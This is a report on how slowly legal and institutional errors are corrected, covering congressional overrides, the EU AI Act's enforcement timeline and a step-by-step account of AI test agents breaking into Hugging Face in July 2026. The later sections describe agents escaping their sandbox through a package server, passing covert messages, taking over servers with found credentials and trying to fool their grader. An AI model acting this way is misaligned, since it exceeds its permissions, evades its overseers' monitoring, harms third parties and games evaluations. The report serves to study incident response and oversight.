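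Agencies could sometimes correct a court's reading of a statute faster than Congress could. In 2005 the Court allowed them to replace some judicial readings of ambiguous statutes with reasonable readings of their own, and Christiansen and his co-authors expected them to use this power more as overrides declined. But in 2024, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, the Court ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. That removed much of the basis for agency corrections and left more of the correcting to Congress.

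### How courts learn of an override

After Congress overrides a decision, the decision remains in the law reports, and a judge or lawyer who finds it still has to discover that a statute has replaced its reading. Christiansen and Eskridge estimated this last part of the delay by measuring the time from each override's enactment to the first court decision or agency document that Westlaw cited as recognising it.

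Recognition of an override took just under six years on average, and just under four for overrides enacted since 1987, possibly because electronic research had become easier. Most recognition came sooner than these averages suggest. Of the later overrides that Westlaw identified, it identified more than half within two years and nearly three-quarters within five.

This measure can overstate how long courts take to adopt an override, because Westlaw depends mainly on someone writing that a statute has superseded a decision. A court may apply the new statute correctly without mentioning the old case, or no dispute may arise for years because everyone is obeying the new rule.

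The measure can also make the delay look too short. The average leaves out 56 cases that Westlaw had not marked as overridden. Almost a third of overrides from 1999 onwards were still unmarked, compared with 10 per cent of those from 1987 to 1998. Even after one court recognises an override, other courts may not have noticed it or may understand the new statute differently.

The figures are therefore most useful as a sign that passing an override doesn't complete the correction. A decision overridden in the 1990s had typically stood for nearly five years when Congress acted, and some people may have lost cases under the old reading for several years after that.

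### Nine years without federal tobacco rules

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules to stop children and teenagers from taking up smoking. The rules prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check young customers' identification, and restricted vending machines and advertising. The agency relied on a 1938 statute that lets it regulate drugs and medical devices. It argued that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

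Tobacco companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as FDA v. Brown & Williamson. In March 2000, the Court held by five votes to four that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco as companies ordinarily sell it. The majority reasoned that the 1938 statute would require the FDA to ban a product it considered so dangerous, yet Congress had passed several later laws on cigarettes that assumed they would stay on the market. The dissenting Justices thought that the statute's definitions covered nicotine and that the FDA did not have to impose a ban.

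The decision closely divided the Court and rejected a federal agency's interpretation. Christiansen and Eskridge found both features to be more common among overridden decisions. Congress still took more than nine years to respond, nearly four times the median for correcting a bad interpretation.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 gave the FDA explicit authority to regulate how companies make, market and sell tobacco products. It also required the agency to reissue its 1996 rules, with some changes. Congress created separate standards for tobacco rather than putting it back under the 1938 provisions for drugs and devices, and prohibited the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. This avoided the conflict that had troubled the majority. The reissued rules on sales to minors took effect in June 2010, more than ten years after the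 Court's decision and nearly fourteen after the FDA had first issued them.

The harm that accumulated between the decision and the override is hard to measure. The FDA had estimated that tobacco-related illnesses killed more than 400,000 Americans each year. At that rate, about 3.7 million died over the period. But most of them had started smoking decades earlier, and rules aimed at minors could not have saved them.

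A better measure would be the number of young people who took up smoking because the rules were not in force. According to the FDA, more than four-fifths of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before 18, so the rules could have had a large effect. But states already prohibited sales to minors, a legal settlement in 1998 had restricted the companies' advertising, and cigarette taxes were rising. In the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from about 35 per cent in 1999 to about 20 per cent in 2009, without the FDA's rules. It might have fallen faster with them, but we can't tell from these totals by how much.

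If the rules would have kept 50,000 teenagers a year from becoming smokers, about 460,000 more people would have become smokers by the time Congress overrode the decision. The harm can last, because a law passed in 2009 doesn't cure someone who became addicted in 2001.

Christiansen and Eskridge found that Westlaw still did not mark the Court's decision as superseded when they published their study, five years after the override. By then the FDA had been regulating tobacco under the new law for years, so Westlaw's delay in marking the decision is a poor indication of when the correction took effect.

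### How legal errors grow

Most errors of this kind grow case by case. If a misreading causes courts to reject 200 valid claims a year, it will have affected 500 people after two and a half years and 1,850 after nine and a quarter. The remedy doesn't have to grow with the harm, because Congress can prevent further losses by amending the same provision in the ninth year as in the first. A feedback loop that takes years can therefore still work if society is willing to accept the losses in the meantime.

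Those losses are usually permanent, because most overrides that restore an earlier understanding of the law apply only to the future. An early version of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 would have reversed some of the Court's decisions retroactively, but Congress dropped those provisions, and the Court later refused to apply the Act to past conduct. Congress overrode Gilbert, the pregnancy decision, after two years, but in AT&T v. Hulteen (2009) the Court still relied on it to hold that AT&T could pay smaller pensions to women who had taken pregnancy leave before Congress changed the law.

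An error is harder to contain when courts extend it to other statutes. In 1989, in Wards Cove v. Atonio, the Court made it harder for workers to challenge hiring practices that disadvantage a racial group without openly discriminating. Congress responded in 1991 by amending the main law against employment discrimination, but it did not make the same change to the law against age discrimination, which uses similar wording. In 2005 the Court followed Wards Cove in interpreting that law. Christiansen and Eskridge cite this as one reason the decision remained influential, along with the override's rather modest scope.

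A correction can even lead courts to misread other statutes. Courts often assume that a difference in wording between two statutes is deliberate. If Congress adds a protection to one law to correct a misreading, a judge may conclude that a similar law without the addition doesn't provide that protection. To prevent this, staff would have to search the entire federal code for similar laws, which Christiansen and Eskridge concede may be too much to ask. They suggest that Congress could instead tell courts not to draw this conclusion on a particular issue.

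Courts can also apply a decision's reasoning to other subjects after Congress has overridden its result. In Brown & Williamson, the majority doubted that Congress would give an agency authority over such an important question without saying so clearly. The override settled the matter for tobacco but did not address this argument. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court relied on Brown & Williamson in limiting the regulation of greenhouse gases from power plants. People disagree about whether the argument is wrong, since its supporters believe that it protects Congress's authority. If it is wrong, the tobacco law could not correct its use in other fields.

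This makes delay more harmful. Suppose the number of disputes in which a reading matters doubles every two years. The number grows about 2.4-fold over a delay of two and a half years, and about 25-fold over the delay of more than nine years in the tobacco case, where the delay ratio is 4.6. Real precedents don't spread this regularly, and the number of cases that courts can hear limits their growth. Still, an override that names one statute may be enough early on but cover only a small part of the problem later.

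People outside the courts also rely on the Court's reading of a statute. In 1968 and 1974, the Court held that cable television companies did not infringe copyright when they relayed broadcast programmes to their subscribers. Cable companies expanded on that basis, although they would probably have grown under other rules too. When Congress overrode both decisions in 1976, it required the companies to pay for many of these programmes but gave them a compulsory licence, so they didn't need each owner's permission. This may have been a sensible compromise, but it also shows that when Congress corrects a reading late, it may have to accommodate businesses and customers who depend on the old rule.

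Once enough people depend on a reading, Congress may no longer be able to correct it. The people who benefit can become numerous or rich enough to block a bill that would have passed in the first year. As the reading spreads, the correction needed also grows, but Congress has no more votes or time for legislation than before.

### Whether the process can wait

The Court seldom suspends the effect of a decision so that Congress can respond. It did so in 1982, when it held in Northern Pipeline v. Marathon that the powers of the new bankruptcy courts violated the Constitution. This was a constitutional ruling, not a reading of a statute, but the practical problem was similar. The Court postponed its judgment for about three months, then extended the period to nearly six. Congress missed both deadlines. The bankruptcy courts kept operating under an emergency rule until Congress passed a new law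 in 1984.

A halt of this kind cannot leave both sides where they were, and it prevents harm only if the old rule is acceptable in the meantime. If the Court has read a statute too narrowly, suspending the decision would protect the people who lose under it, but if the reading is right, the suspension deprives the other side of rights that Congress had already granted.

### The case for correcting slowly

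Some of the delay is deliberate. The Constitution requires both chambers, and normally the President, to agree to a bill before it becomes law, which gives opponents time to find mistakes in it. A correction passed quickly can introduce new errors, which are then as hard to remove as the ones they replaced.

Congress has sometimes responded quickly to a Supreme Court decision and then had to legislate again. In 1978, in TVA v. Hill, the Court held that the Endangered Species Act prohibited the completion of a dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress amended the Act that year, but the amendment did not save the dam, and Congress had to pass a second law that did so directly. In 1975, the Court limited judges' power to make losing parties pay their opponents' lawyers. Congress passed a statute the next year that allowed such payments in civil rights cases. In 1991, the Court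 held that this statute did not cover the fees of expert witnesses, and Congress had to override that decision too.

More time may also help Congress identify the real problem. A few cases seldom show how a reading works across many industries and courts, and Congress can overreact to one dramatic result, as a controller with too much gain does. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that Congress hesitates to make isolated changes to complicated regulatory schemes, perhaps because one change could affect the rest unexpectedly. The Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 followed a commission's recommendations and years of hearings and negotiations. It overrode ten decisions as part of a general revision that took account of both creditors and debtors.

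Faster correction is especially risky when only one side has influence in Congress. If the Justice Department loses a criminal case in the Supreme Court, it can often get Congress to override the decision, and few legislators want to defend convicted criminals. Prisoners and defendants almost never get an override. Faster overrides would correct the readings that prosecutors dislike and leave the others in place.

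But much of the delay doesn't improve the law. Congress wasn't carefully studying the pension decisions while they stood, and a bill that waits years for a place on the agenda may receive no more scrutiny than one that waits months. Christiansen and Eskridge propose a way to shorten the wait without skipping the review. If six Justices certified a problem to Congress and the responsible committees in both chambers approved a bill, each chamber would have to consider it under a fast procedure without filibusters. The committees could still take the time they needed. But the procedure would depend on the Justices recognising the problem, so it would help least with readings that most of them still think are right.

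## Laws on artificial intelligence written while the technology changes

Legislators who regulate artificial intelligence have to write rules for a product that changes while they work. Cigarettes, by contrast, changed little between the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000 and 2009, when Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The European Union's AI Act is the best case to study, because lawmakers rewrote part of it before finishing it and postponed another part before it applied.

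### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text, including rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
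| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 87 |

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use. It prohibited a few uses and set strict requirements for others that it classed as high-risk. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme well, because they can do many different tasks and their developers can't know what each customer will do with them. EU governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. The position their ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already had a section on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added its own rules for such models in June 2023.

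The final law requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

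Lawmakers took about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for the models behind it, and another 32 months passed before anyone could enforce them. Much of that delay was deliberate, since companies need time to prepare and regulators need time to hire staff.

The high-risk duties have taken longer still. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble gives as the main reasons that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

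### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

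By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, most prominently in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

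On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies' incident reports did not give a full picture. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

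It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think it doesn't cover testing, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen says companies must always report an incident. If the lawyers are right, the drafters assumed that danger begins when a product reaches customers, but the first serious incidents happened earlier. The exemption may not apply to a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it.

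Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen still called opening investigations a possible next step after the requests for information. An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removing models from the market. It also argued that the EU needs to be able to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations.

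The Act's closest measure to a halt is removing a model from the market. This would protect European customers, but an American company could keep training or testing the model in the United States.

### Measuring how fast the technology changes

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then have an AI model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

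chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person three hours or less.

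METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The doubling time depends on the period used to estimate it, so the 24 months between the Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers contain four to eight doublings.

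| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 48 times |
| Estimates from mid-2026 | about 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | about 295 times |

The four-month figure comes from two later estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. The pace could change again, for instance if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them.

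Most of the tasks behind these measurements have a clear goal and can be scored automatically, unlike much real work. METR has few very long tasks and considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can tell from its data how many doublings had taken place by August 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model that fails half the time may also be of little use where mistakes have serious consequences.

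The time horizon measures capability, and harm need not grow at the same rate. Harm also depends on how many people use a model, what they let it do, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims protect themselves. If harm doubled once a year, it would grow fourfold in 24 months, while the time horizon grew 64-fold. Harm could also accumulate steadily, or stay near zero until models can do something dangerous and then rise suddenly. The delay ratio is therefore six doublings for capability and unknown for harm.

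As AI capabilities grow, a rule that depends on a model's size or abilities can be wrong within a year or two, but a ban on social scoring doesn't become outdated when models can work on longer tasks. Delayed enforcement is therefore a greater problem for the duties on advanced models than for those on particular uses, although the latter have been postponed for longer.

### Acting too early or too late

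David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. The required correction therefore grows while people wait for feedback. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still change after discovering a mistake, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he didn't think would solve the dilemma.

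In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the pacing problem as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology. In discussions he took part in, some people insisted that only binding law could govern it, and 15 years later the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

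The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma can call for different remedies. Governments that are merely slow should act faster, but if they also lack knowledge, acting faster may only produce the wrong rules sooner.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers should usually not try to keep up with technology, because they have to guess how it will develop and large companies have the strongest incentive to influence the resulting law. He adds that agencies then find rules hard to update, since each change needs analysis and consultation and has to survive challenges in court. He argues that general law on fraud, negligence and defective products already covers most harms, and that courts can apply it to new facts once they know what happened.

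Part of his argument rests on the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule. Drivers can follow it easily, but someone has to set it in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the details to whoever judges the case. Standards cost more to apply but become outdated more slowly.

His main example of a statute that went wrong is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to punish hackers who broke into government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Because the act also punished people who exceeded their authorised access, it could be read to criminalise checking private e-mail at work in breach of an employer's policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Van Buren v. United States (2021).

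A mistaken law can also spread beyond the place that passed it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) point to a California rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers complied by using flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier fear that AI laws in large markets such as California or the EU will spread in the same way.

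### What the European sequence supports

Dickinson is right that the first draft of the AI Act didn't fit the technology. If the EU had adopted the 2021 text unchanged, the Act would have had no specific duties for the models that mattered most two years later. The standards meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules were also not ready in time, and according to the Omnibus, such delays made the burden heavier than expected.

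Probably only a few models had reached the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations when negotiators agreed on the text, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Dickinson and Frazier criticise such thresholds because rules meant for exceptional models end up covering ordinary ones. Covering them may still be right, since a model doesn't become harmless when others catch up with it. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models.

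This history gives less support to the claim that early statutes lock in mistakes. Lawmakers closed the gap on general-purpose models while the Act was still a draft. They later postponed the high-risk duties in only eight months, counted from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. They also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package, but the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

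Postponing a duty is probably easier than adding one, because the affected companies want the delay and no authority has to prepare for it. The speed of the Omnibus therefore doesn't show that the EU could tighten its rules for advanced models in eight months.

The pacing problem explains only part of the delay. Of the 79 months from the proposal to the first high-risk duties, lawmakers used 39 to write the law, and preparation takes up the other 40. Legislating twice as fast would have saved about 20 months, but if the standards had still been late, companies would have waited longer for them after the law was finished.

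Dickinson's alternative also involves delay. Congress extended the computer crime law in 1996, and the Supreme Court rejected its broadest reading only 25 years later. Lower courts disagreed for much of that time. Dickinson could blame a badly written statute, but courts also need time to settle how general law applies to new cases, and if they get it wrong, Congress typically takes years to override them. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow, but argue that slowness can be better than locking in mistakes.

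Whether that answer works depends on the harm. If a chatbot defames people one at a time, each victim can sue, and developers will gradually learn from the judgments what to avoid. Waiting for real injuries is reasonable as long as the damage stays small enough to compensate, but not if the first injury could be enormous or if the harm compounds while the case is in court. Dickinson and Frazier partly accept this, since they would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks. The remaining disagreement is about how likely such risks are and whether anyone can identify them in time.

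### Devices for changing the rules sooner

Several devices let governments revise rules without repeating the whole legislative process. Each shortens a different part of the delay.

The Commission can use a delegated act to change details of a law, such as the 10²⁵ threshold, if Parliament and the governments have specified in advance that those details can be changed this way. Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This shortens the decision, but three months is most of the time METR's horizon takes to double, and the Commission has to draft and consult first. Under the Omnibus, it has until August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that remove overlaps with product-safety laws. A delegated act also can't fill a gap that nobody foresaw, so the Commission could not have used one to create duties for general-purpose models if the Act hadn't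 mentioned them.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favour such clauses because supporters of a rule would have to show that it works. A sunset clause limits how long a bad rule can last, but it doesn't add missing ones, and a deadlocked legislature may let a useful rule lapse. The period would have to be short, because METR's horizon would double 15 times in five years at the recent rate.

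Another suggestion is a sunrise clause, which delays a law until regulators are ready to apply it. The Commission proposed something similar for the high-risk duties, which would have begun once standards and other support were available, and no later than the present dates. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates limit the delay and give companies certainty, but the standards could be late again.

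Soft law, such as guidelines and codes of conduct, avoids most of the legislative delay because nobody has to pass a statute. Its weakness is in getting companies to comply. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Successful programmes tended to have indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. In stem cell research, for example, leading journals enforce agreed standards indirectly by publishing only research that has followed them.

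The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is soft law linked to a statute. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Experts finished the code less than a year after the Act entered into force, while the formal standards for high-risk systems were still delayed.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting rules are meant to help governments learn sooner that something has gone wrong. The main ones for advanced AI are in the EU's Act and code, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), and New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027).

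| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code, most advanced models | 15 days for serious harm; 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the model's involvement |
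| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

For the most advanced models, the EU Act requires reports only "without undue delay", and the code sets the number of days. The deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk.

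All of these deadlines shorten the time between a company learning of an incident and the government learning of it, but not the time the company takes to notice the incident. If Virkkunen is right that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, the reporting period may start weeks after the error, or never. In those cases, continuous monitoring of the agents would help more than a shorter deadline.

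The definition of an incident can matter as much as the deadline. Under the Californian law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent could break into another company's servers without falling into either category, and the law would not require a report to the state, even though the break-in might warn of something worse.

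How much a shorter deadline helps depends on what officials can do with the report. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours could be decisive while an attack is still in progress, if someone is ready to warn other targets or have the system shut down. It would matter little for revising the law. Nearly four months after the July intrusion, the Commission was still asking basic questions about that summer's incidents, and the shorter deadline would have saved at most 12 days of that time.

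## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, timed step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI discovered a week later that they were its own.

There were therefore two correction loops. Hugging Face could end the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI began stopping them 54 days after agents first gained forbidden access to the internet, and one of its teams had noticed such access around the time it first occurred.

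The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, with some safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server to install software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

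### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't get. It left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the server as a message board. On 26 May, agents got the server to contact internet sites for them. The same day, in an unrelated task, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository. OpenAI found no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion.

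In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before and used them until early July.

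The agents' traffic finally overloaded the server late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and took the server offline. They blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, revoked a shared credential and put a rebuilt server into service early on 6 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. According to OpenAI's later account, however, the rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect.

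OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The first of the agents later active on the message board started at about 21:00 that evening (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Three hours later, agents were on the internet again through another weakness in the same server. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others.

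The delay since May had probably strengthened that tendency. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that agents probed its systems increasingly often during one of this model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. The uncorrected error was therefore growing before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

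### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the last, which comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. All are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Hours since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | |
| 8 July, 16:01 | They set up a new message board | 16 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | They run code in a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet | 16 |
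| 10 July, 09:41 | They share 14 working Hugging Face user credentials found online | 25 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data to an agent | 19 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 |
| Early on 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | under 13 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | at least 33 |

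Published accounts disagree about when the attack began. The agents broke into the program at Modal, which they later used as a base, on 9 July, and entered Hugging Face on 11 July. Fortune dated the hack to 9 July, and Hugging Face's reconstruction also starts that day, at 02:28. The technical report puts the agents' first command at Hugging Face at 16:07 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00, but OpenAI's blog post quotes an agent reporting that it had run a command there at 17:24.

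Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of 163 an hour over four and a half days. The important advances came much less often, at intervals of 11 to 25 hours up to the first command on a Hugging Face server. Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop its losses, whereas someone who checked the agents' activity every morning and evening could have stepped in between most of the stages of this attack, provided they recognised what they saw.

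The agents shared discoveries much faster than they made them. The Hugging Face server's credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after it first returned internal data, and agents working on other problems could use them at once.

### How the attack grew

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

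Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the answers.

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's grader did not make the kind of check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

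The agents divided the work. One with a large budget assigned jobs to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but over 90 per cent of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

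This growth is hard to describe with a doubling time. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, and within six hours 76 had. On 11 July the share of active agents taking part in the attack jumped from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent after one agent showed that a Hugging Face server would return internal data.

Hugging Face's count of recovered actions per day, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, is just as uneven:

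| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Between 10 and 11 July the count rose nearly sevenfold, which would mean a doubling time of about nine hours. At that rate there would have been about 52,000 actions on 12 July, more than 13 times the number recovered. The count is also a poor guide to danger, since it was low on 10 July, when the agents found the credentials that made the intrusion possible.

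These figures are approximate. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in this analysis, expected that others remained and could not rule out deliberate deception.

### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

The agents entered Hugging Face early on a Saturday, and the last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the agents were inside for at least 43 hours before anyone noticed, about three-quarters of the total, and Hugging Face then needed at most 14 hours to shut them out. The company has since changed its alerts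 so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have added to the delay.

AI helped shorten the later parts. Hugging Face used language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it estimates took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

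Hugging Face could correct the error without finding its source. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. Knight's staff had been in a worse position because they kept their router running while they tried to find which part of their own system was at fault.

By then, many of the agents had already stopped, including the most important coordinators. They stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, roughly nine hours after the first command on a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. OpenAI didn't yet know about the intrusion, so this can't have been a deliberate response to it. Some of the fall in activity on 12 and 13 July was therefore luck, and the intrusion's quick end is weaker evidence of what defenders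 can handle than it seems.

### How OpenAI found the cause

After being shut out of Hugging Face, the agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems again between 13 and 19 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They still had no reason to connect this activity with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them, two of which it had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. The companies recognised the connection only when they compared their evidence. OpenAI disclosed its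 responsibility on 21 July.
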